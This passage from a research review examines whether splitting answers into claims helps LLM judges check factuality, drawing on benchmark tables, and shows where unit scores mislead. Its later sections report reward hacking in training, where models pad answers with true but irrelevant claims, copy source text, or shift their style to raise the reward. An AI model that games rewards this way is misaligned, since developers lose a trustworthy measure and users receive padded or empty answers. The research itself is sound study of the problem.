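| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
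| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate scored 7 to 16 points below the rubric, while splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21 points above it. A fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6, ran only the rubric and the split-candidate design, and it also did better with the rubric on ASQA, by 9.5 points.

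A judge that called every ASQA candidate supported would score 50%, and two of the judges scored only slightly above that when they split the candidate. GPT-4.1 labelled only 16% of the half-answers as partial, and Gemini Flash Lite 12.5%. For example, one question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate gives only the first date. When Opus split the candidate, it returned "supported" because the candidate's one date is in the reference. When it split the reference, it had to check the candidate for both dates, and it returned "partially supported".

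Zhang tested whether the wording of the prompt explained candidate splitting's lower score. On a sample of 50 ASQA candidates, Opus still scored 78% when the candidate-splitting prompt explicitly asked for completeness, while three versions of the rubric scored 88% to 94%. Giving the judge more room to write did not close the gap either.

Splitting the reference used about 28% more tokens than the rubric on ASQA. On QAMPARI it used 63% to 69% more, with almost the same accuracy, because the rubric's judgments were already correct more than 99% of the time. Splitting both texts used the most tokens on every dataset, and on ASQA it was clearly less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

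On TruthfulQA, the order of the first two designs reverses. Splitting the candidate beat the rubric by between half a point and 3.3 points, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. In one example, the question was which side of the road you have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer was the right-hand side. Opus labeled the candidate partially supported when it used the rubric, but correctly labeled it unsupported when it split the candidate. Zhang hypothesizes that checking claim by claim helps a judge notice contradictions.

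#### Three limits of the experiment

The requested output format puts the verdict before the lists of claims, so the lists can inform the verdict only if the model works through the claims before starting the formatted reply. Of the 7,200 replies from the first two designs, 5,686 contained only the formatted object, so in most calls the judge probably reached a verdict before writing down any claims. The experiment is therefore a better test of telling a judge to split than of a pipeline that extracts the claims first and then judges them.

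The test also suits reference splitting unusually well. No ASQA or QAMPARI candidate contains a false statement, so a judge is not penalized for ignoring everything outside the reference. Zhang made the partial candidates by removing answers from the reference, so a judge that checks for each of the reference's claims repeats almost exactly the operation that produced the labels.

Zhang labelled 60 candidates by hand, and the hand labels matched the constructed ones in 51 cases. The other nine were all ASQA half-answers that Zhang considered fully supported. In one of them, the question was when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, and the candidate correctly gives 6 December 1865. The constructed label is "partially supported" because the reference also covers the amendment's passage, which was not part of the question.

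| Judge | Labels used | Split the candidate | Rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 of 60 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | By hand | 54 of 60 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 of 60 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | By hand | 54 of 60 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 of 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | By hand | 55 of 60 | 53 | 52 |

The ranking reverses completely for all three judges. The gaps are small, and the single labeller may have known the judges' verdicts, so these figures cannot establish which design people would prefer in general. But they show that which design ranks first depends on whether omissions count as faults.

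Reference splitting can also be too strict on ordinary answers. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions in their own words, and the judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of these 100 answers as fully supported. Some of the answers were incomplete, so not every rejection was a mistake, but the verdicts were of very little use for finding out whether the answers were true. The rubric agreed with the labels more often than candidate splitting did on this set as well, though the labels were poor. Zhang made the "partial" versions by cutting the answers short automatically, and 25 of the 100 differed from the full answer only by an extra full stop.

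### Splitting a sentence that is already short

Zhang's judges could see the whole answer. *MiniCheck* reports an older test, from 2024, in which the judge checked each fact in isolation. Each input was a single sentence paired with a document, not a long response. The researchers split the sentence into facts, usually two to four, had the judge check each one against the document, and accepted the sentence only if every fact passed.

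| Judge | Balanced accuracy on whole sentences | Change after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (the most accurate of the small verifiers) | 74.7 | −1.4 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6 | +0.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | +1.1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | −1.9 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | −3.3 |

Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy. Of the seven small verifiers, four became slightly more accurate and three became less accurate. Splitting also costs two to four times as much because each fact needs its own check, so the researchers advise against it unless it clearly improves accuracy. The most accurate small verifier may have had little to gain because its training data already required it to check every part of a sentence.

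The same paper tested rewriting sentences to stand alone, without splitting them. The rewriting changed 11% to 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but no judge became more accurate. The judges may have easily guessed the missing context from the documents.

Both results apply when the judge already has the right document. A pipeline that still has to search for evidence may need short, self-contained claims to find it, and *MiniCheck* also notes this exception.

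#### Easier checks against added noise

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) argue in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that a trade-off explains why some studies report gains from splitting and others report losses. A short claim is easier to check than a compound one, but splitting adds noise through badly written claims and the extra verdicts that have to be combined. Splitting improves accuracy only when the benefit of easier checking outweighs the added noise.

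A small error rate on individual facts is enough to cancel the benefit of splitting, because a single rejected fact fails the whole sentence. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true sentences when it reads them whole, and each sentence contains three facts. If errors are independent, splitting does worse on true sentences once the judge wrongly rejects more than 3.5% of true facts. If the splitter also garbles 2% of the facts so badly that the judge rejects them, splitting does worse once the judge wrongly rejects more than about 1.5% of the rest.

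For sentences with one false fact, the benefit of splitting depends on whether the judge catches that fact more easily in isolation. For example, a judge might miss 30% of such sentences when it reads them whole. If it also misses 30% of the false facts in isolation, splitting lowers the share of missed sentences only to 28%, and only because the judge sometimes wrongly rejects a true fact in the same sentence. If it misses 10% of the false facts in isolation, it misses about 9% of the sentences. GPT-4's near-zero change in *MiniCheck* would fit a judge that could already find the false part of a short sentence without splitting.

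#### Triples

*RefChecker* (2024) splits responses into triples and labels each one entailed, contradicted or neutral, where neutral means that the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. Like Zhang's candidate-splitting prompt, it checks only what the response contains, so it ignores omissions. According to *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025), RefChecker's results matched human annotations better than those of three earlier methods, including FActScore, by 6.8 to 26.1 points.

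Those figures compare complete systems that differ in how they extract and check claims as well as in unit size, so the margin cannot be credited to triples. Lu and colleagues also found that finer units do not suit every judge.

### Whether each part has its own evidence

A judge given one short claim and a lot of evidence still has to find the relevant lines. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that this explains many of the conflicting results. They split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students read news articles from around the time of each event, marked the sentences that settled each sub-claim, and labelled it true, false or unverified.

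Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true or false. In one arrangement, it received the whole rumour and all the evidence. In another, the prompt listed the sub-claims and repeated the full evidence after each one. In a third, each sub-claim came with only the sentences the students had marked for it. Both split arrangements also gave the model the students' verdict on every sub-claim.

| What the model received | Verdicts on the sub-claims | Macro F1 |
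|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all evidence | – | 56.4 |
| Sub-claims, full evidence repeated | From the students | 58.7 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | From the students | 62.7 |
| Sub-claims, full evidence repeated | None | 58.1 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | None | 54.9 |

With the students' verdicts, matched evidence raised the score significantly, by 6.3 points. Repeating the full evidence raised it by 2.3 points, which was not significant. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when the evidence is fine-grained and matched to each part.

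The last row of the table shows that matched evidence alone was not enough. Without the students' verdicts, it scored 54.9, lower than the whole rumour. In practice, nobody has correct verdicts for the parts in advance, because the judge has to produce them. The 6.3 points are therefore an upper bound on what matched evidence could achieve, and Akhter and colleagues describe the setup that way.

In a more realistic version, Qwen3-14B first labelled the sub-claims itself and then used those labels to judge the rumour. It scored 59.6 with matched evidence and 43.4 with repeated evidence. The first score is higher than the score for judging the whole rumour, but it may not be a real gain, because it comes from a smaller test set, varied by several points between runs, and relied on evidence that people had selected by hand. The combination of wrong sub-claim labels and repeated evidence did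 far worse than not splitting at all.

The paper also reports that a labeller that often answers "unverified" does less damage than one that gives wrong verdicts, but the evidence for this is thin. A second labeller, a small trained network, answered "unverified" for 35% of the sub-claims, against 16% for Qwen. With matched evidence, the rumour verdicts based on its labels scored 58.4, slightly below the 59.6 with Qwen's, and the scores varied even more between runs. It recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen recognised 31%.

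Even with the correct verdict on every part, the model reached a macro F1 of only 62.7 when classifying rumours as true or false. Either it combined the verdicts poorly, or the rumours' labels did not always follow from the labels on their parts. Better splitting would not have helped much in either case.

Akhter and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other fact-checking datasets. Neither has evidence for individual sub-claims, so they could only repeat the full evidence for each one, without any verdicts on the sub-claims. On 163 claims about COVID-19, the score went from 73.7 to 72.5, a difference that could be due to chance. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a broader collection, it fell from 75.5 to 68.8. Each MMM-Fact claim comes with six to ten sources. Repeating them for every sub-claim makes the prompt much longer, so some of that drop may be due to length rather than splitting.

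### Large gains under an unclear rule

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Its system uses a language model to split each claim, checks the parts for missing names or numbers and for remaining compound sentences, and repairs what it can. A version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to compare claims with evidence then judges each part. The table gives its accuracy on five datasets in which every claim is either supported or refuted.

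| Dataset | Whole claim | CREDENCE's split | FActScore-style split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (short claims based on Wikipedia) | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth (health news) | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |
| LIAR-PLUS (political statements) | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact (scientific findings) | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |

The gains run from 0.2 points on FEVER, where most claims already state a single fact, to 25.8 on SciFact. As the last column shows, using a different splitting prompt with the same verifier changes the result by anywhere from a loss of 19.7 points to a gain of 21.3. An experiment that tries only one splitter could therefore show a large gain or a large loss from splitting.

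Tran and colleagues describe two different rules for combining the verdicts. In their account of the method, the whole claim gets the most common label among its parts. In their discussion of SciFact, they write that the system does not use a majority vote and that a single refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim. Their example is a claim about a gene variant in nerve cells that has two supported parts and one refuted part. The system correctly answers "refute", which a majority vote could not produce. The example fits the second rule, but they do not make clear which rule produced the figures in the table.

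The choice matters because most SciFact claims are refuted. By the paper's count, 64 are supported and 124 are refuted, so a judge that always answered "refute" would be right 66% of the time, 12 points better than the verifier did on whole claims. If one refuted part is enough to refute a claim, splitting gives the verifier several chances to answer "refute", which alone can raise accuracy on this dataset. The verifier with splitting still beats always answering "refute" by 14 points, which is a fairer estimate of its success than the 25.8-point gain over whole claims.

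Two other results support the same conclusion. Only 12% of the SciFact claims join separate assertions with a word such as "and", so splitting such claims can explain at most half of a 25.8-point gain. In a related comparison on four datasets, FActScore-style splits raised accuracy on three but did not improve the ranking of true claims above false ones on any of them. One would expect this pattern if splitting mainly made the verifier more likely to output "refute". A useful control would be to make the verifier equally strict on whole claims and measure how much of the gain remains.

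The gains on FEVER, PubHealth and CovidFact are small. The CovidFact result is reasonably consistent with that of Akhter and colleagues, who found no significant change on a selection of claims from the same dataset.

### Numerical claims

Splitting can also lead a judge to check the wrong details. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 2,495 real claims involving quantities and dates, each labelled true, false or conflicting. The model wrote ten separate chains of reasoning for each claim. The final verdict was either the most common one or the one from the chain picked as best by a second model, trained to recognise sound reasoning. They tested both methods with and without first turning the claim into yes-or-no sub-questions.

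| How the verdict was chosen | Sub-questions | F1: true | F1: false | F1: conflicting | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common verdict | No | 34.9 | 68.6 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Most common verdict | Yes | 37.5 | 69.3 | 32.3 | 46.4 |
| Best chain | No | 44.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| Best chain | Yes | 43.8 | 76.3 | 35.2 | 51.8 |

Splitting made almost no difference to the vote and lowered the better method's score by 1.5 points. The largest losses were on conflicting claims, where one would expect splitting to help most because they often contain both right and wrong parts.

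Chungkham and colleagues found that some sub-questions were about side issues and drew the model away from the main point. They call this reasoning drift. It also occurs without splitting, but each additional sub-question is another opportunity for it. For example, one claim said that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure, and another gave an equivalent amount in dollars. The model treated the two numbers as a disagreement and answered "conflicting".

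They also argue that ten chains of reasoning already cover the different aspects of a claim, so the sub-questions add little. If so, splitting may help less as models do more reasoning before they answer. This experiment used a small 2024 model, so it doesn't show whether that is true of current models.

### Splitting a long response into sentences

Most of the tests so far began with a sentence or a short claim. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used long responses, which are closer to the outputs that people want to split. In this benchmark, models answer from a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support.

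To choose a prompt for their judges, they tested seven on 402 human-labelled responses. The response-level prompt encourages the judge to think step by step before giving one verdict, "accurate" or "inaccurate". Another prompt has the judge label each sentence, quote the passage that supports or contradicts it, and give a reason. Others use spans, which are stretches of text within the response.

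| Judge | Prompt | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Unsupported responses passed | Supported responses failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Response-level | 61.9 | 83.3% | 72.6% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sentence by sentence | 56.0 | 64.8% | 33.9% | 35.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Implicit spans (its best) | 70.2 | 83.5% | 45.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Response-level | 48.8 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 4.1% |
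| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sentence by sentence (its best) | 71.5 | 87.0% | 56.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | Response-level | 51.5 | 84.7% | 93.6% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | Sentence by sentence (its best) | 69.7 | 80.5% | 32.3% | 17.2% |

With the response-level prompt, Gemini and GPT-4o passed more than nine in ten of the responses they should have failed. When GPT-4o judged sentence by sentence, it passed about a third of them. Accuracy is a poor measure of this improvement because about six in seven responses should have passed, so a judge that passed everything would be right about 86% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell when it caught more errors. By macro F1, which gives equal weight to responses that should pass and responses that should fail, each judge did best with a prompt that had it assess smaller pieces.

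The sentence prompt also differs from the response-level prompt in that it requires quotations and includes an instruction to be very strict. A milder version without that instruction scored 66.0 with Gemini and 66.8 with GPT-4o, still well above the response-level prompt, so strictness accounts for only a small part of the difference. The quotations may account for more, but no prompt in the test separates their effect from that of splitting.

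Claude is the exception. It scored lower when judging sentence by sentence than when giving one overall verdict, and it failed more than a third of the good responses. A response passes only if every sentence passes, so wrongly rejecting a single sentence was enough to fail a good response. Adding another check to the sentence prompt made all three judges fail more good responses. Gemini failed 21% of them, GPT-4o 39% and Claude 49%.

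Jacovi and colleagues chose the best of seven prompts for each judge using the same responses on which they report results, which slightly inflates the winning prompts' scores. Only around 60 of those responses were bad. The gaps for Gemini and GPT-4o are too large for either fact to explain. However, all the judges date from 2024, and the best prompt evidently depends on the judge. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the team tested judges and prompts again, on 320 labelled responses, when the benchmark's second version replaced its judges.

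These results are compatible with those in *MiniCheck*. The most plausible explanation is that a long response has many places where a judge can overlook an error, and going sentence by sentence makes the judge check each one. A single sentence has few such places, so splitting it further helps little. No study here tests both steps with the same judge and texts, so this explanation has not been demonstrated.

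### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What it varied | What the judge worked on | Which design won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, ASQA and QAMPARI | Splitting the candidate, the reference, both or neither | Short answers that omit part of a reference | Splitting the reference on ASQA; on QAMPARI it tied with the cheaper rubric |
| Zhang, TruthfulQA | The same | Misconceptions that contradict a reference | Splitting the candidate was level with the rubric or slightly better |
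| *MiniCheck* | Whole sentences or single facts | Sentences with a document | No clear winner; single facts cost two to four times as much |
| *RefChecker* | Complete systems, including the type of unit | Responses with a reference | The system with triples, but the effect of the unit is not isolated |
| Akhter and colleagues | Whole claims, parts with repeated evidence, or parts with their own evidence | Rumours and other complex claims | Parts with their own evidence, if the correct verdicts on the parts are supplied; repeated evidence brought no significant gain and one clear loss |
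| Tran and colleagues | Whole claims or two kinds of split | Claims from five fact-checking datasets | CREDENCE's split, by 0.2 to 25.8 points, under an unclear aggregation rule |
| Chungkham and colleagues | With or without sub-questions | Claims about quantities and dates | No splitting, by 1.5 points, with the better way of choosing a verdict |
| Jacovi and colleagues | One verdict per response, or a check of each sentence or span | Long responses with a document | Sentences for two judges, spans for the third |

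## Where unit scores misrepresent the whole text

A judge can correctly accept every claim in a text that still misleads readers or wastes their time. The text may leave out information, which a judge can catch by checking the text against claims split from a reference. Separate verdicts also miss faults in how the claims are chosen, ordered and connected. These faults matter most when developers train a model to raise its unit score. Padding only distorts the score in an evaluation, but in training the model can learn to produce it.

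### True statements in a misleading order

Suppose a source reports that a fire destroyed Ilona Varga's laboratory, and that afterwards she insured her new equipment and quarrelled with her assistant, who moved to Toronto. A model writes that Varga insured her equipment and quarrelled with her assistant, a fire then destroyed the laboratory, and the assistant moved to Toronto. Readers may suspect Varga of fraud or the assistant of arson. If the splitter drops the word "then", the source supports all four claims and precision is 100%.

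*JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of how models slant true information, cites research on "paltering", in which people strategically use true statements to create a false impression. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that splitting a claim can preserve its truth but lose what it implies.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie from such texts. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini list the events in each one. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new text from them one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the previous ones. The amount of shuffling is

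(number of reversed pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of events. In the Varga example, the fire comes after two events that it really preceded, so two of the six pairs are reversed and the value is 0.33. Each summary has four false versions, from "easy", with 80% to 90% of pairs reversed, to "extreme", with only 5% to 15%. People who checked 200 of the false versions found that nearly all had changed the meaning and left the individual events intact.

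The table shows how often each evaluator scored a true summary above a reordered one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | What it checks | Easy | Extreme | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
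| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims and the order of events | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance, because it gave high scores to both true and reordered summaries. The same model did almost 14 points better when it read the whole text, but it still misranked more than a third of the pairs.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as Varga's profession, and checks each one against the source. A model then sorts the confirmed events twice, once as they happened in the source and once as they happen in the text. The score is

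α × S(events) × S(order) + (1 − α) × S(descriptions).

S(events) and S(descriptions) are the precision of each group, α is the share of facts that are events, and S(order) is one minus the share of reversed pairs. If we add to the reordered Varga text that she was a chemist, α is 0.8 and the score is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 = 0.73, whereas its FActScore would be 1.

The order score counts every reversed pair equally, which may explain why DoveScore does poorly at the extreme level. In a text with ten events, an extreme version reverses three to six of the 45 pairs. That lowers the score by less than 15%, even if one of the reversals shifts the blame for a crime.

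A splitter can also keep some of the order of events inside the claims. Magomere and colleagues' prompt tells the model to list relations in time, such as one event following another, before it writes any claims. But the prompt handles one sentence at a time, so it misses any order that the text conveys only through the sequence of its sentences.

### Claims that are true but worth little

A model can also raise its precision by stating the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2 to write biographies that were either full of trivial facts or repeated one easy fact in different words. They scored the biographies with FActScore before and after filtering the claims with their own method, Core.

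| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before repeating it can raise the score.

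Core works between the splitter and the judge. It gives each claim i a weight wᵢ and chooses which claims to keep (xᵢ = 1) or drop (xᵢ = 0) so as to

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 if either of claims i and j implies the other.

The condition removes duplicates. "Varga was a chemist" and "Varga was a Hungarian chemist" cannot both stay, because the second implies the first. A further condition requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the text. The weight measures how surprising a claim is:

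wᵢ = min over h of −log P(claim i | h),

where h stands for statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "Varga is a person". A claim that follows from one of these has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero, and Core leaves it out. Suppose a biography says only that Varga existed, was a person, breathed and took her degree in Vienna. Its precision is 75%, but with Core it is zero, because the only informative claim is false.

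The weights also discourage hedging. A model can hedge about where Varga studied by writing that she took her only degree in Budapest and in Vienna. An ordinary splitter separates this into two claims, and the judge marks one of them true. Core tends to keep the joint claim, which is far less probable than its parts, and the judge rejects it.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals, but they never did when Core was used. These experiments show that Core resists the manipulations it was designed for, but Jiang and colleagues did not collect human judgments of importance, so they did not test whether Core keeps the claims people care about.

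Models pad their answers even without such training, often with claims that are informative but off topic. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) call these filler claims in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found them in about two fifths of the long answers from several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing irrelevant claims lowered VeriScore precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the filtering model was right about only 55% of the claims it had removed. SAFE's relevance test has the same weakness.

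### Structure and consistency

Unit scores miss qualities that depend on how the parts of a document relate to each other, such as the structure of the surveys in LongJudgeBench. They can also miss contradictions. A perfect checker would reject at least one of two contradictory claims, but real checkers depend on the evidence they find. For example, a report might say in its introduction that a company has 40 employees and in its conclusion that it has 60. If the search returns an old web page that supports the first claim and a recent one that supports the second, the judge will accept both.

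The judge has to compare the claims with one another to find the conflict. Thirty claims make 435 pairs and 300 claims make 44,850, so checking every pair soon takes a lot of compute. Checking pairs would also miss conflicts among three or more claims, such as department sizes that do not add up to the stated total.

Someone who reads the whole document can compare its statements but may still miss contradictions. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which people struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart. *LegalWiz* (2025) planted contradictions in long legal documents and tested several ways of finding them. Combining an LLM with a classifier trained to decide whether one statement contradicts another gave the best balance between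 missed contradictions and false alarms.

### Unit scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If irrelevant or empty claims raise the reward, the model is likely to produce more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, encountered this problem when they trained models with a fast version of VeriScore. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model answered that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it.

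The precision term, F / (T + 1), partly offsets the advantage that plain precision gives to short answers. F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 if that claim is supported, while an answer with nine supported claims and no others scores 0.9. The experiments used this term alone and with two additions. The first rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The second rewards relevance, which an answer earns when a small model prefers it to the untrained model's answer. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

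| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second reward produced the most accurate answers by claim-level scores, but those answers had the lowest win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. Inspection showed that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The relevance term removed most of this problem but slightly reduced precision. Some improvement in win rate was to be expected because the term closely resembles that metric, although the two used different judge models.

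Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this method and did not reproduce the gains. On biographies, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. Their run used a tenth as many training steps as the original and updated only a small add-on to the model, so it cannot refute the original result.

They also found that an answer's reward rises with its number of filler claims, because the relevance term has little influence on the total. A model could therefore hack the reward by adding filler, but the short run does not show that training made filler more common. Filler appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, at the low end of the range for the models that answered at length.

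#### One verdict on the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, score the whole response instead of individual claims. Their program retrieves eight passages for each response, and a verifier reads the response and passages together. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They compared this binary reward with a VeriScore reward on the same two models. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are general tests in which an LLM judge compares answers.

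| Model | Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.2% | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriScore | 46.9% | 38.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Binary | 37.7% | 43.0 | 12.5 |

Both rewards made the answers more accurate, but only the VeriScore reward clearly lowered their general quality. After training with the binary reward, the larger model's biographies contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues blame VeriScore's partial credit, which lets a model gain a little by adding safe generalities. Under the binary reward, adding them gains nothing if an error remains. The researchers still split the answers into claims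 to measure the results.

The two rewards differ in what they penalise as well as in unit size. VeriScore penalises a claim when the search finds no evidence for it, while the binary reward penalises only contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three intermediate designs: VeriScore converted to pass or fail at 50%, a claim-level score that penalises only contradictions, and a whole-response rating from 0 to 10. All three had problems. The model exploited the 0 to 10 rating by writing in styles that the verifier rated higher, so scoring the whole response was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

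A closer test of splitting would give a reward only if every claim passes. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a reward, with deductions for bad formatting and low information density. An evaluator can therefore combine claim-level checks with all-or-nothing scoring.

All-or-nothing rewards can favor answers that say almost nothing, because such answers contain no errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues' model wrote brief, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes the same problem with a reward that requires every sentence to be supported, and proposes adding a rubric for what the user asked.

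Later results cast doubt on the binary reward's advantage in accuracy. *Only Say What You Know* reports training four models with each reward. For each model, the two rewards' average scores on five benchmarks differed by at most 0.7 points, and each reward scored higher on two models. But the benchmarks used VeriScore's F1, which ignores relevance, so they could not have detected the loss of quality that Chen, Asai and colleagues found.

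#### Copying the source

When a model answers from documents, it has an even easier way to raise its unit score. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models with the share of sentences that the retrieved passages support. A copied sentence is almost always supported. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s(c) and s(a) are the support rates of copied sentences and of those the model writes itself, the reward is

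R = s(a) + ρ(s(c) − s(a)).

If s(c) is 98% and s(a) is 90%, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the reward from 93.2% to 95.6%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Qwen3.5-9B's reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of expected short answers that appeared in its responses fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A penalty for drifting from the original model stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. A penalty on copying led the model to refuse 64.5% of the questions.

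### Are added checks enough?

Defenders of unit scores can reply that these are flaws in particular scores, which evaluators can fix without giving up the units. Pham and colleagues' solution is good evidence for this. They give a sentence credit only if it is mostly not copied, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer.

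Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate among sentences that models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences among them rose by 46%. Two LLM judges rated the answers about as good as the untrained model's. Human annotators who checked one model's answers found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. A sentence-level reward without the first two tests increased copying in every setting, so using smaller units did not solve the problem by itself. One drawback of the method is that models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer.

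Other researchers add checks on the whole answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies a fixed penalty for every claim and gives the entire answer a reward of −1 if its relevance, verifiability or faithfulness falls below a threshold. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general quality score and a length penalty.

Judges that read the whole text also miss many errors. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models and found that their performance depended on the length of the response and the position of the error within it.

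MontageLie supports both halves of the reply, with a qualification. Checking the order of events raised claim-level scoring from chance to slightly above the best whole-text judge, which was itself often wrong. But DoveScore led GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text by only one point, and fell slightly behind it at the extreme level. Its sorting step also requires the full list of events, so the fix gives up some of the isolation between units. The fix covers only order, the one fault that Zheng and colleagues set out to catch, so a text that misleads through emphasis would pass.

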